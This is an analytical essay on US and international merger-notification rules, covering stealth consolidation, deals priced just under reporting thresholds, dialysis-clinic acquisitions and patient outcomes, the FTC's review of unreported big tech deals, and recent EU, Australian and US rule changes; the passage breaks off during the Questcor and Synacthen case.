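Kepler and colleagues report his estimate as up to 324 additional mergers between competitors a year in the following decade. The acquired firms had combined annual revenue of $53 billion. The authorities blocked only about 13 mergers of any size a year before the amendment and 9 a year after it. Stapp (2019) quotes those figures from the study's sample of over 57,000 mergers in a critical review, *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*. Wollmann (2018), in *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”*, points out that blocked mergers understate enforcement, because firms restructure most challenged deals instead of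 abandoning them. But even several times 13 is far below 324, so deals that the authorities would have examined and stopped can't account for most of the additional mergers. Most are deals that firms would not have proposed under the old rules.

Losing deterrence does not necessarily cause harm, though. Lawyers told Kepler and colleagues that a second request takes six months on average and costs the firms $5 million to $10 million whatever the size of the deal, which is a quarter to a half of the price of a $20 million purchase. Competitors have more reason than other firms to expect a second request, so the old rules probably deterred some whose plans were harmless.

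The estimate may also include some deals that only changed in size. If a firm bought a $45 million rival instead of a $60 million one, it would add one merger to the newly exempt group and remove one from the comparison group. The gap between the groups would grow by two, although the total number of mergers stayed the same.

### Deals priced just under the line

A firm whose deal is slightly too large to be exempt can try to lower the price. The HSR Act forbids firms to structure a deal to avoid reporting it, and by 2021 the penalty exceeded $42,000 a day. But an authority can punish a firm only if it notices the deal. Buyers of competing drug projects seem to have favoured deals just below the threshold, and Kepler and his co-authors wanted to know whether firms in other industries did the same.

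The study covered 19,886 US deals from 2001 to early 2020, excluding finance, utilities, property and hotels. It grouped the deals into bins $2.5 million wide, based on their distance from that year's reporting threshold. The expected number of deals in each bin was the average of the numbers in the two bins next to it. Just below the threshold there were 176 deals, 45% more than the expected 121. Just above it there were 96, about a third fewer than the expected 141.

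This method probably exaggerates the excess. If firms move deals from just above the threshold to just below it, the upper bin loses deals and the lower bin gains them, and each distorted count is used to calculate the expected count for the other. The published figures imply that the bins on either side of these two hold about 146 deals (below) and 106 deals (above). A straight line between those counts gives about 133 expected deals just below the threshold. The actual count was 176, about a third more. That is still a large excess, and it is within the 28% to 45% range that Kepler and colleagues report.

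Several checks suggest that the reporting rule causes the bunching. The researchers tested 100 false thresholds up to 25% above or below the real one, and none produced as sharp a break. They found no bunching at the following year's threshold. They also found none among hotel and property deals, which firms never have to report, or among deals already exempt because of the size of the parties. And firms weren't just delaying deals until the annual increase in the threshold. Of 55 deals that only the new threshold would exempt, firms announced 26 in the three months before the increase and 29 in the three months after.

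A typical buyer has to cut the price by about $1.5 million to $2.7 million to get below the threshold, and the seller has to agree. This is easier with a private company, which has no stock-market value to compare with the price. The buyer can also use an earnout, a later payment that depends on how well the acquired business does. The buyer's board must estimate the earnout's value in good faith, and a low estimate can bring the total below the threshold. The buyer can also compensate the seller outside the stated price by insuring the seller's former directors against lawsuits, at an average cost of about $1.2 million, by bearing more of the risk of later claims, or by giving the seller's chief executive a job.

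The evidence is strongest for jobs. The seller's chief executive kept a job or a financial stake in 80% of deals up to 10% below the threshold and in 68% of those up to 10% above it. An executive who accepts a lower price in return for a job does so partly at the other owners' expense. Earnouts appeared in 16% of deals just below the threshold and 11% of those just above it, a difference that could more easily be due to chance. The insurance figures rest on even fewer deals, 30 of 78 below the threshold and 17 of 64 above it.

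Most firms would gain little from avoiding a report. The authorities issued second requests for only about 3% of reported deals in these years, so avoiding that risk would save the average firm $150,000 to $300,000, while a year's penalties for evading the law could exceed $15 million. Avoiding a report makes more sense for firms that expect an investigation. Consistent with this, Kepler and colleagues found that the bunching came mainly from competitors in the same state and competitors in concentrated industries. However, this pattern depends on statistical adjustments. In the raw figures, competitors made 28% of the deals just below the threshold and 26% of those just above it.

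The effect on competition is less certain. The industry's average gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods) rose by 1.1 percentage points more in the year after a merger between competitors just below the reporting threshold than after one just above it. Rivals' share prices also rose slightly more when a merger below the threshold was announced. A merger that only made the buyer more efficient should hurt its rivals, so their gains suggest that investors expected higher prices throughout the industry.

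But in the published results, the share-price estimate is significant only at the 10% level. One purchase of about $60 million also seems too small to raise a national industry's margin by a full percentage point. Buyers may have chosen industries where margins were already rising.

The evidence on product prices covers only three mergers. After a beauty products merger just below the threshold, rivals raised the prices of products like the target's by 5.5% relative to their other products. Prices did not clearly rise after an infant products merger just above the threshold or a food merger well below it. One deal can show that harm is possible, but it is too little evidence to estimate how common harm is.

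Bunching also involves very few deals. There are at most 55 extra deals over 19 years, or about three a year, whereas Wollmann estimates hundreds for the 2001 change. A firm buying a rival for $10 million is already far below the threshold and has no need to adjust the price, so a search for deals just below the threshold will miss it. Wollmann found no bunching in dialysis, yet unreported purchases there did a great deal of damage.

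### One small purchase in a town with two clinics

Suppose a town has two dialysis clinics under separate owners, each with 40 patients, which is close to the national average. Each patient brings in $10,000 a year more than the cost of treatment. If clinic A spent another $80,000 a year on nurses, the better care would attract ten more patients, eight of them from clinic B and two who would otherwise have dialysis at home. Those ten patients would bring in $100,000 a year, more than the extra spending on nurses, so clinic A hires them.

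Now the owner of A buys B. The eight patients who would switch from B to A are worth nothing extra to the owner, who already profits from them. The nurses bring in only two new patients, worth $20,000, but still cost $80,000, so the owner lets them go.

Wollmann's model of the industry works in the same way. Let *x* be the quality of care at clinic A, *s* the number of patients at A and *t* the number at B. Let *m* be the profit per patient, which for simplicity is the same at both clinics, and *k* the cost per patient of a further unit of quality. While A is independent, it raises quality until

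*m* × d*s*/d*x* = *k* × *s*

The left side is the profit from the patients whom a little more quality attracts, and the right side is the cost of giving that quality to the patients A already has. After the purchase, the owner also counts what happens at B, and the condition becomes

*m* × (d*s*/d*x* + d*t*/d*x*) = *k* × *s*

Since B loses patients when A improves, d*t*/d*x* is negative. This shrinks the left side, so the owner lowers quality until the two sides balance again. If A competed on price instead, the owner would raise the price for the same reason.

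In the 2021 version of the dialysis study, yearly survival fell by about 0.47 percentage points more after exempt purchases than after reported ones for every 1,000 points that a purchase would add to the HHI. The purchase of B adds 5,000 points. If the effect is proportional, survival falls by about 2.4 percentage points, or roughly two more deaths a year among 80 patients. The data are consistent with anything from almost no additional deaths to nearly four a year.

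The buyer must report the purchase of B to the FTC only if the whole deal is large enough. If the owner of B has no other clinics and sells it for $4 million, the buyer doesn't have to report the deal. If B belongs to a chain of 20 clinics and the buyer takes them all for $80 million when the threshold is $75 million, it must report the whole deal. The FTC will then probably make it sell one of the two clinics in the town to someone else. If the chain has only 18 clinics and sells for $72 million, the deal is exempt. The other clinics may be hundreds of miles away and make no difference to patients in the town.

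### Reported and unreported dialysis deals

Wollmann's dialysis study covers about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017, of which about half were reportable. The FTC usually requires a divestiture rather than stopping a whole dialysis merger. The firms must sell clinics in places where they compete with each other, and may then complete the rest of the deal. Divestitures prevented around 300 of the ownership changes.

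Merger filings are confidential, so Wollmann had to infer which deals were reportable from the number of clinics in each deal and the usual price of a clinic. He checked this by looking for traces of the filings in public notices and company reports. He found traces for 99% of the purchases he had classed as reportable and 0.5% of those he had classed as exempt.

Among reportable purchases, the divestiture rate was almost zero when the purchase barely changed local concentration, and approached 90% when it would have created a highly concentrated market. Among exempt purchases, the rate stayed close to zero even when the purchase created a monopoly. Deal size made no difference to the rate among reportable purchases, which suggests that the gap did not arise because FTC staff preferred to work on big deals.

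Without the divestitures, the average reportable purchase would have raised the HHI by 503 points and the average exempt one by 477. The actual increases were 150 points for reportable purchases and 547 for exempt ones. The two groups still differed five years later, so the clinics that firms had to sell generally survived as competitors.

Wollmann then examined patient outcomes, adjusting for differences in age and health. After exempt purchases that added more than about 500 points to the HHI, the yearly survival rate fell from 86% to 84%, and the hospitalisation rate rose from 64% to 68%. Yearly deaths therefore rose by a seventh, from 14 to 16 in every 100 patients. Both rates had been stable before the purchases.

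Reportable purchases with a similar predicted effect on concentration did not lead to a similar decline, presumably because the FTC had removed the harmful parts of those deals. This helps to explain why David Cutler, Leemore Dafny and Christopher Ody had earlier found that mergers between national dialysis chains had no meaningful effect on quality. The mergers they studied were all large enough to report.

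These comparisons are evidence about detection more than deterrence. If fear of a challenge had kept firms from proposing harmful purchases, the reportable purchases should have had smaller predicted effects on concentration than the exempt ones, but the averages were almost the same. This is probably because large chains buy each other whole and expect to sell the clinics that overlap. When Fresenius bought Renal Care Group in 2005, it acquired about 450 clinics and agreed to divest 103. A firm that wants only the one rival clinic in its town would gain nothing if it had to divest that clinic, so the prospect of review would be more likely to deter it.

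Wollmann also estimated the effect of requiring firms to report every dialysis merger in the period. He applied the divestiture rates for reportable purchases to the exempt ones, used his model to predict the quality of care, and put a dollar value on the years of life saved. The benefits came to about $2.1 billion, and the additional cost to the FTC was $10 million.

The cost is so low partly because he expects firms to drop most harmful mergers once they have to report them. In the 2021 version, he assumed that no firm would propose a merger if the average chance of divestiture across the target's clinics was above 50%. That is plausible, but it makes deterrence an assumption of the calculation, not a finding. The calculation also omits firms' filing costs, though these would have to be very high to change the conclusion. At $100,000 for each of about 2,000 exempt clinic purchases, they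 would total $200 million, about a tenth of the benefits.

### The objection that nobody had shown harm

Responding to the study of the 2001 change, Stapp accepted its method and its finding about investigations but thought claims of harmful "stealth consolidation" were unwarranted. The study counted two firms as competitors if they had the same four-digit industry code, and these codes usually cover far more than one market. Two funeral homes in different states, for example, have the same code but don't compete for customers. Stapp cited work by Werden and Froeb on 80 price-fixing indictments. In 52 of them, the coded industry was at least 100 times as large as the market the cartel affected.

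Stapp also argued that the data could not distinguish harmful mergers from useful ones, and that the authorities blocked so few mergers in any year that nobody could tell whether enforcement had really changed. Wollmann himself had been cautious about policy. In a passage that Stapp quotes, he wrote that the benefits of a higher threshold "could be large", since it frees the authorities to pursue other cases.

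Wollmann's dialysis study addresses these points for one industry. He treated each county as roughly one market and got similar results when he drew a 20-mile circle around each clinic instead. He measured harm directly, in deaths and hospital stays. The FTC had also required enough divestitures for him to show clearly that enforcement depended on notification.

The hundreds of additional mergers a year after 2001 did not necessarily do similar harm. Such harm is especially likely in dialysis, because patients can't travel far and new competitors struggle to enter. When Kaiser applied to open a clinic on Maui, where Liberty Dialysis had a monopoly, Hawaii approved the plan within a year, but Liberty's challenges then delayed it for about three more years. In an industry that is easy to enter, higher profits would soon attract a new competitor. Well-informed customers can also alert regulators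 to mergers that firms don't have to report. The FTC has prosecuted several exempt mergers elsewhere in health care, and Wollmann assumes that insurers often tipped it off.

However, exempt mergers between competitors increased more after 2001 in dental laboratories, home health care, hospitals and medical devices than in dialysis. It remains an open question whether small mergers in other industries do as much harm, as Chicago Booth, the business school where Wollmann then worked, acknowledged in its account of the study.

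Aggarwal and Baxamusa's *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* provides some evidence from the wider economy. It covers purchases of one listed company by another between 1998 and 2019, mostly within $50 million of the threshold. It found no bunching, but a listed company has a public share price, so the buyer can't easily disguise its value. After exempt mergers, the combined firms cut research, patenting and investment more than after reported ones. Their rivals' profits rose, which is hard to explain if the firms were only cutting duplicated research, because becoming more efficient should have hurt their rivals.

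The sale of a listed company is public, so FTC staff could have read about these mergers in the newspapers. If the exempt mergers still did more harm, secrecy can't be the whole explanation. Aggarwal and Baxamusa suggest that an authority that has once reviewed a firm is more likely to keep watching it, and that the firm behaves accordingly. To test this, they compared the exempt mergers a buyer made before a reported merger with those it made afterwards. Investment and innovation fell more after the earlier mergers. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because firms may also change in other ways as they make more acquisitions.

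### Chains built one purchase at a time

A chain can become very large through small purchases alone. Eliason, Heebsh and colleagues (2020), in *How Acquisitions Affect Firm Behavior and Performance*, studied more than 1,200 purchases of independent dialysis clinics by large chains. At about $4 million a clinic, these purchases would total nearly $5 billion.

The chains cut costs by replacing highly skilled nurses with technicians and by assigning more patients to each employee and each dialysis station. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How acquisitions affect firm behavior and performance*, patients at the acquired clinics became 6.1% more likely to be hospitalized in a given month, and survival among new patients fell by 1.3% to 3%. Other measures of care quality were mixed. The chains chose which clinics to buy, so the acquired clinics may have differed from the others in unmeasured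 ways.

This harm comes from how the new owner runs the clinic, so it can occur even where the chain has no other clinic nearby and the purchase adds nothing to the HHI. Wollmann controls for each chain's usual quality of care, so the fall in survival he attributes to lost competition comes on top of this effect. Notification alone would do little about it, because an authority that looks at local concentration would see no reason to object. Still, a chain can cut quality further where patients have nowhere better to go, so purchases that remove local rivals make its methods more profitable.

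Private equity funds, which buy businesses with investors' money and usually aim to resell them within a few years, also build chains from small purchases. Wollmann says their deals face especially weak notification requirements because of how the rules treat the funds' investment structures. There is no central register of mergers, so nobody knows how many businesses have been sold in unreported deals.

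## How unreported deals were found and how the rules changed

There is no register of mergers, so anyone counting the unreported ones has to use other records. The FTC ordered five companies to list their deals. Economists compared the deals companies had announced with the total they had spent on acquisitions.

### Ordering companies to list their deals

In February 2020 the FTC ordered Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to list every deal they had completed between 2010 and 2019 without filing under the HSR Act. It used a power to gather information for general studies, so it did not need to suspect anyone of breaking the law. FTC staff checked the companies' lists against four commercial databases and told the companies about deals that seemed to be missing. The FTC published the results 19 months after the order in *Non-HSR Reported Acquisitions by Select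 Technology Platforms, 2010–2019* (2021).

The main analysis covers 616 deals worth at least $1 million.

| Value of deal | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $5 million | 145 | 23.5% |
| $5 million to $10 million | 93 | 15.1% |
| $10 million to $25 million | 162 | 26.3% |
| $25 million to $50 million | 84 | 13.6% |
| $50 million to that year's threshold | 38 | 6.2% |
| Above that year's threshold | 94 | 15.3% |

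The first five rows add up to 522 deals that were exempt because of their value. If the threshold had stayed at $10 million, as in the original Act, 378 of the 616 deals would have been large enough to report, although some would have qualified for another exemption.

The 94 deals above the threshold were exempt for other reasons. In the middle range of prices, a deal is exempt if the target has too few sales or assets. Purchases of foreign companies or assets can also be exempt, for example if they bring in little revenue from the United States. The FTC did not publish a breakdown by exemption, but 31 of the 94 targets were foreign, so the foreign exemptions probably explain no more than about a third of these deals.

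People also quote totals of 819 and "over 1,000" from the same study. The 819 includes 101 "hiring events", in which a company hired at least a quarter of the non-sales staff of another firm or team within a year, and 91 patent purchases. The remaining 627 deals include the 616 and 11 others that appear to have been worth less than $1 million. The companies also reported about 50 more deals below $1 million and 160 financial investments, which brings the total to about 1,030.

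Wollmann describes the larger total as more than 1,000 unreported mergers, but "mergers" is too strong because the total includes patents, hires and passive stakes. About 560 of the 819 transactions gave the buyer control of a business or a substantial part of its assets.

The FTC found that counting debts would have lifted three more deals over the reporting threshold, and counting later payments to the sellers would have lifted nine. That is at most 12 of the 522 deals below the threshold, although he writes that many would have been reportable if both had counted. Later payments were part of 79% of deals, but these companies seldom needed them to avoid a filing, since most of their purchases were far too small to report.

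Between 39% and 48% of the targets were less than five years old, depending on which database's founding dates are correct. About 77% of the deals included non-compete clauses, which stop founders and key employees from working for or starting a rival for some time. Such a clause can reduce competition more than the purchase of the product does, because the people best placed to build another one have to wait. But buyers of small businesses also ask for these clauses for ordinary reasons, mainly to stop the seller from starting a competing business nearby.

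The study can't show how many of the deals were killer acquisitions. The FTC published only combined figures for the five companies to protect confidential information. It did not assess whether each target competed with its buyer or trace what happened to the target's products.

### Finding hidden deals by subtraction

The FTC's method would be very slow for thousands of companies. Barrios and Wollmann (2022), in *A New Era of Midnight Mergers*, instead used US accounting rules, which require a listed company to publish the total cash it spent on acquisitions each year, even if it never mentions the individual deals. They subtracted the known deal prices from that total to get the combined value of the other deals.

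In Wollmann's example, a company reports spending $60 million in cash on acquisitions in a year. A commercial database lists two purchases, one for $25 million and one with no price. The second must have cost $60 million − $25 million = $35 million. (The published example gives $45 million, evidently a slip.) If two purchases had no published price, the subtraction would give only their combined value.

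Some buyers pay partly in their own shares, which don't appear in the cash total. Let *C* be the cash a company spent on acquisitions in a year, *v* the price of a disclosed deal and *c* the fraction of it paid in cash. The value of the undisclosed deals is then

*U* = *C* − the sum of *v* × *c* over all disclosed deals

A disclosed purchase for $100 million, 40% of it in cash, reduces *U* by $40 million. The formula assumes that buyers paid for all undisclosed deals in cash. This is reasonable for small purchases, because issuing shares requires more public filings and has a large fixed cost. Where the assumption is wrong, the method underestimates the hidden total.

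The method also depends on the database having the right prices for disclosed deals. To check this, Barrios and Wollmann looked at companies that had made an all-cash purchase but no acquisitions in the year before or after, and so probably had no unreported deals. The prices in the database closely matched the totals in the companies' accounts.

One study found $2.3 trillion of undisclosed deals between 2002 and 2016, about 30% of all mergers by value and nearly 80% by number. The total excludes purchases by private companies, which don't have to publish comparable accounts. But "undisclosed" includes deals that a company announced without a price, so much of the $2.3 trillion may have been public in some form.

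Wollmann used the same technique to revise his estimate of stealth consolidation. Earlier work had left out deals without a published price, which make up about 60% of his sample of US mergers. For exempt mergers between competitors from the 2001 amendment to 2011, the deals with known prices affected $273 billion of output. He estimates that those without known prices affected another $385 billion, for a total of about $658 billion.

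The second figure is much less certain than the first. The subtraction method gives individual prices for only some of the deals, all by publicly listed buyers, and Wollmann assumes that the other deals without prices were similar in size. If private buyers make smaller purchases, the estimate is too high. But he also lowers the estimate by leaving out every deal with an implied value above $101 million, the main threshold in 2022, even though some larger deals for patents and other intellectual property would have been exempt. Both figures measure how much business these mergers involved, which is weak evidence of whether customers were worse off.

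### Why firms keep the price quiet

Deals without published prices rose by nearly 50% relative to other deals in the decade after the 2001 amendment. The two groups had moved together before it. A company might leave out the price of a small deal because investors wouldn't care, but that alone should not have caused the rise, because the amendment changed what firms had to tell the authorities without changing what investors wanted to know.

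Deals without prices showed a similar change. Among them, mergers between competitors rose and fell with other mergers until 2001, then became much more common by comparison. Wollmann concludes that firms were keeping quiet at least partly to avoid the authorities. The authorities already know about reportable mergers, but they may find out about an exempt one through its announcement.

Lawyers have given this advice openly. Barrios and Wollmann quote Mason and Kam's 2013 guide to exempt deals, which warned that even a press release or newspaper article could alert the agencies. Other lawyers wrote in 2017 about "detection risk", the risk that anyone notices the problem.

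Still, leaving out the price is weaker protection than hiding the whole deal. It makes a deal look less important, but FTC staff can find the deal in the same commercial database that Wollmann used to count these mergers.

Better evidence comes from a rule that forces companies to disclose deals. A listed company must report a purchase to investors within four business days if the price reaches 10% of its own assets. Among 7,286 deals exempt from antitrust reporting, the share with such a report jumped from 37% to 71% at that threshold, and the share that were between firms in the same industry fell from 42% to 31%. There was no such fall among deals that firms had to report to the antitrust authorities anyway. We would expect this pattern if publicity deterred some purchases of competitors.

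The working paper had not been peer reviewed, and its result depends on deals close to a single threshold. The paper reports no cluster of deals just below that threshold, which suggests that firms weren't cutting deal prices to escape the rule. The comparison may understate the effect, because buyers below the threshold don't have to disclose their deals, and any undisclosed purchases of competitors are missing from the 42%.

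Managers who keep a profitable purchase secret deprive current shareholders of an immediate gain, because investors who heard about it would bid up the buyer's shares. Private equity funds face less of a trade-off because they have no public shareholders to inform. Barrios and Wollmann think this gives the funds an advantage in buying close competitors.

Rules that protect investors can therefore also help merger authorities, though unintentionally, and relaxing those rules can make the authorities' work harder. In January 2021 the US securities regulator reduced what listed companies must disclose about their acquisitions. A New York lawyer who supported the change had pointed out that increased market power might count as a "synergy" and be "extremely sensitive".

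### Thresholds based on the price

In Europe, the main problem was that reporting thresholds depended on sales. When Facebook bought WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014, WhatsApp had hundreds of millions of users but so little revenue that the deal fell below the EU's thresholds. The European Commission reviewed the deal only because three member states could have reviewed it under their own laws and Facebook asked for a single EU review instead.

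Germany and Austria responded in 2017 by adding thresholds based on the value of the deal, €400 million in Germany and €200 million in Austria. The target must also do significant business in the country. These rules can catch an expensive start-up with few sales, but not a cheap target such as a single dialysis clinic. The main US threshold is already based on value and was far below Germany's throughout the period when American chains were buying clinics unnoticed.

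### Illumina and Grail

The Commission tried to close the gap across the whole EU without new legislation. Article 22 of the EU's merger regulation lets a member state ask the Commission to examine a merger that affects trade between member states and threatens competition. The article was written when some countries had no merger control of their own. In March 2021, as Wollmann notes, the Commission published guidance encouraging national authorities to also refer mergers below their own thresholds.

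The first big test was Illumina's purchase of Grail for about $8 billion. Illumina was the leading maker of DNA sequencing machines. Grail was developing a blood test to detect many kinds of cancer early, and both Grail and its rivals relied on Illumina's machines. The Commission feared that Illumina would favour Grail and hold the rivals back. Grail had no sales in the EU, so the deal did not have to be reported to the Commission or to any member state.

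France asked the Commission to review the deal, and several other countries joined the request. Illumina completed the purchase in August 2021 while the Commission was still investigating. The Commission prohibited the merger in 2022, fined Illumina €432 million in 2023 for closing early, and ordered it to sell Grail. The FTC had also challenged the deal in the United States. Illumina separated from Grail in June 2024.

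In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had never had the power to review the merger, because a national authority could not refer a deal that it had no right to examine under its own law. Thresholds exist partly so that firms can tell in advance whether they need approval and from whom, and the Commission's reading would have left them unsure. If the thresholds no longer caught the right mergers, it was for legislators to change them. The Commission's decisions, including the fine, no longer had effect.

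This merger was large and publicly announced, and the authorities on both sides of the Atlantic knew about it in time. But the Commission lacked jurisdiction, which better detection would not have given it.

### Powers to call in smaller deals

The ruling left another route open for countries with a call-in power, which lets an authority review a merger that falls below its notification threshold. Such a country can examine the deal under its own law, so it may also be able to refer it to Brussels. Italy introduced a call-in power in 2022, Ireland in 2023 and Denmark in 2024. Sweden, Hungary and Lithuania already had one.

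Italy used this route within weeks of the ruling. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was buying Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software distributes work among such chips. The deal was below both the EU's and Italy's ordinary thresholds, but Italy called it in and referred it to the Commission, which approved it without conditions in December 2024. Nvidia still challenged the referral in court, arguing that it brought back the uncertainty the Court of Justice had just rejected.

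The dispute is mainly about how predictable a call-in power needs to be. A firm can find its sales in its accounts, but it can't know whether an official in one of 27 countries will become worried about its deal. Time limits help, such as Italy's requirement that the authority act within six months of completion. Turnover conditions can also rule out the smallest cases. But an authority can only call in a deal it has heard of, so the power is much less useful against purchases that nobody announces.

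The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest online platforms to inform the Commission of planned purchases of digital businesses, even if the deals are not otherwise reportable. It gives the Commission no new power to block mergers. A British expert panel had recommended a similar requirement in 2019. Britain has no general duty to notify mergers, but since January 2025 its authority has been able to review a purchase based on the size and market share of one party alone, even if the other has hardly any sales. This test is aimed at killer acquisitions, where the danger comes from the buyer's market position.

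### Australia counts earlier purchases

Merging firms in Australia used to decide for themselves whether to approach the competition authority. Since 1 January 2026 they have had to notify it of mergers above set thresholds and wait for approval. Under the basic test when the system began, firms had to notify if their combined Australian sales were at least A$200 million and either the target's Australian sales were at least A$50 million or the deal was worth at least A$250 million worldwide. Buyers with sales above A$500 million had to notify if the target had sales of at least A$10 million.

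Under these rules, a buyer must add up the sales of businesses it acquired in the previous three years that supplied the same or similar products, leaving out the very smallest. A series of purchases can therefore become reportable even if none would be on its own. The US system does not add up purchases from unrelated sellers.

The FTC has tried to monitor particular buyers instead. In July 2021 it dropped a 1995 policy against routinely restricting future deals by firms that had pursued anticompetitive mergers. It could again require such firms to get approval for purchases in the affected markets for at least ten years. The requirement can cover small deals too, but only if the FTC has already caught the buyer pursuing an anticompetitive merger.

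### State laws in the United States

Washington and Colorado now require firms to send the state attorney general a copy of their federal merger filing, according to Mondaq's *The HSR Rollercoaster*. These "mini-HSR" laws give a second authority the chance to object, which may matter when the federal agencies are short of staff or reluctant to act. The laws don't help states find exempt mergers, because firms make no federal filing for them.

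A more ambitious bill, which the New York Senate passed in 2021, would have required notice of mergers in which the target had at least $9.2 million of sales or assets in the state. A later version raised the figure. Some states have also passed separate laws for health care. Indiana, for example, requires notice of mergers involving health care businesses with assets of $10 million or more. That would cover a small hospital or a large group of doctors, but a single dialysis clinic might fall below the threshold.

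### The expanded federal form

Federal officials spent much of this period arguing over what companies should have to disclose about reportable mergers, and did not change the reporting threshold apart from its annual adjustment. The notification form had changed little since the late 1970s. In October 2024 the FTC adopted a much longer form by a unanimous, bipartisan vote, and it took effect on 10 February 2025.

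Firms filing the new form had to explain why they were merging, where their products overlapped and how they supplied each other or each other's competitors. They also had to list major customers and give more information about directors and minority investors. Steptoe's *Update On New HSR Rule* (2025) explains that the agencies had previously requested such material only from firms whose first filing raised concerns.

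The new form could have helped indirectly with stealth consolidation. Buyers already had to list some earlier acquisitions in the same line of business, and the new form asked targets to do the same. An authority might then learn of several unreported deals by a chain, but only once the chain made a reportable one.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sued in January 2025, and Judge Jeremy Kernodle struck down the rule on 12 February 2026. Milbank's *HSR "Re-Form"* (2026) describes his two grounds. First, the HSR Act lets the FTC demand only information that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether a deal may break the law, and the FTC had not shown that the form's benefits outweighed its costs. Second, he found the rulemaking "arbitrary and capricious", the usual US standard for striking down an inadequately reasoned regulation.

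An appeal court suspended the judgment for a month while it considered a longer stay, then refused the longer stay on 19 March. The FTC went back to the old form the same day but still accepted the new one from firms that chose to use it, according to National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Lifts Stay on Court Order Vacating New HSR Form* (2026). FTC staff can still ask for the information the old form leaves out during the waiting period, but a firm may decline unless the agency issues a second request.

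On 25 March the FTC and the Justice Department asked the public how to improve the form. They had received 55 comments when the comment period closed on 26 May. National Law Review's *HSR Form Dispute* (2026) reports that the appeal court agreed to pause the case until 31 December 2026 while the agencies reviewed the comments, with a progress report due every 60 days. The FTC has told the court that it expects to propose a new rule by the end of the year. In the latest account, National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers*, the agencies were still considering the comments and had not published a proposal.

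The Chamber's own comment objected to the agencies calling the 2025 version the "updated form", since the court had found that version unlawful. Mondaq's *Antitrust HSR Update* points out that which form the agencies start from matters for the next lawsuit. They can present a new rule as a reduction in paperwork if they start from the 2025 form, but must justify every addition if they start from the old one.

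Most of the other business commenters accepted that some additions were useful. The law firm Dechert wanted to keep the section in which firms explain why their products don't compete, since a good explanation can avoid a long investigation. It also favoured collecting documents from the person leading the deal. It wanted to drop or narrow the repeated lists of directors, the reporting of supply links with third parties, and a rule on draft documents that depended on the capacity in which a board member had read them.

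The agencies also asked about exemptions and about deals in which a firm hires a start-up's staff without buying the company. A new rule could therefore cover transactions that the 2025 form did not.

### The case against wider reporting

The most obvious objection to the new form is the time it takes. The US government estimated that the old form took 37 hours on average, and the FTC expected the 2025 form to add 68. Most of that time is spent on harmless deals. The American Hospital Association argued that the agencies couldn't read everything they were asking for in 30 days, according to *Chamber of Commerce sues FTC over 'unlawful' premerger changes* in Becker's Hospital Review.

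When the FTC proposed the changes, its chair at the time, Lina Khan, pointed out that the legislators of 1976 expected about 150 filings a year, whereas the agencies now often received that many in a month. She was arguing that staff needed better information to sort through them. But the volume of filings also makes it risky for Congress to lower the threshold without giving the agencies more staff, because they might receive thousands of extra filings and overlook the dangerous ones.

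A shorter form for small deals would meet much of this objection. A company buying a dialysis clinic could give the clinic's address, the price and the locations of its own clinics, and an official could see within minutes whether the two sides competed. Wollmann's estimates suggest that the benefits of notification in dialysis would far exceed the costs. It is unclear how many other industries are as easy to check, so it would make sense to start with local health care and extend the duty to other industries if it worked.

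Even in health care, hospitals and doctors disagree about whether more scrutiny would help. In comments summarised in Mondaq's *Too Much Or Not Enough?*, the hospital association said that heavier reporting might discourage mergers that struggling hospitals need. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, wanted more disclosure, including about how mergers affect health workers' pay. Both groups have an interest in the outcome, since hospitals are often the buyers and doctors often end up with a new employer.

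Uncertainty is a stronger objection to call-in powers than to notification. A low notification threshold may be a nuisance, but a firm can tell whether it applies, whereas under a call-in power it may have to negotiate a deal without knowing whether anybody will review it. American firms already face similar uncertainty, because the authorities can challenge an exempt merger even years after it closes. A short notice followed by a fixed deadline for objections could leave them with less uncertainty than they have now, provided the authority gave up the right to challenge the deal later. Authorities would be reluctant to give up that right after such a brief review.

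The third objection is that wider reporting could discourage people from founding start-ups. Many founders and their investors expect to make their money by selling to a larger company, and a month's delay can be serious for a business that is running out of cash. If the most likely buyers are a few large firms, even a small risk of a blocked sale might lower what early investors will pay.

This is a fair worry, but reporting a deal doesn't block it, and US agencies investigate only about 2% of reported deals in depth. The founders with the most to lose are those whose best offer comes from a close competitor. That competitor may be paying partly to remove a rival, so a high price for the founder doesn't necessarily mean that customers gain. It is harder to say how many start-ups would never begin if such offers became less likely, because companies that were never founded can't be counted.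 Neither side in the argument over the HSR form has offered a good estimate.

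## Deals that were seen and not stopped

An authority can fail to stop a harmful deal because it never hears of it, because it hears of it but doesn't realise that the buyer is gaining power, or because it objects too late to bring back the lost competition. The statistical studies compare mergers that firms had to report with mergers that they didn't, so they are mostly about deals that authorities never noticed. They are less useful for understanding deals that were publicly known.

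Individual cases are more useful for understanding deals that were seen and not stopped, because they show who knew what and when. Questcor bought the US rights to Synacthen, a drug that might have competed with its own. Facebook bought Instagram. More recently, large AI companies have made licence-and-hire deals, in which a firm licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company. All of these deals became public almost immediately.

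| Deal | Date | First known inquiry | Formal challenge | Delay from deal to challenge | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questcor and Synacthen | June 2013 | By November 2013 | January 2017 | 3 years 7 months | Settled in 2017 |
| Facebook and Instagram | 2012 | 2012 | December 2020 | About 8 years | Meta won in November 2025; FTC appeal pending |
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | July 2024 (UK) | None in the UK | – | Cleared in the UK in September 2024 |
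| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | Soon after the deal (US) | None by September 2026 | – | Inquiry open |

We can't estimate how often authorities miss a dangerous deal from a handful of chosen cases. These cases are well known because somebody objected to them, while thousands of other public deals went unchallenged. Most of those were probably harmless, so the lack of a challenge isn't in itself a failure.

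### Questcor and Synacthen

Questcor's drug Acthar contains the hormone ACTH from pig pituitary glands. It is a standard treatment for infantile spasms, a rare and serious seizure disorder that begins in the first two years of life. Questcor bought Acthar in 2001 for $100,000 plus modest royalties, when a vial cost $40. In August 2007 it raised the price overnight from $1,650 to $23,269, and by January 2017 a vial cost $34,034. Treating one infant could cost more than $100,000. Doctors in Europe and Canada used Synacthen, a synthetic version of the hormone that cost far less.

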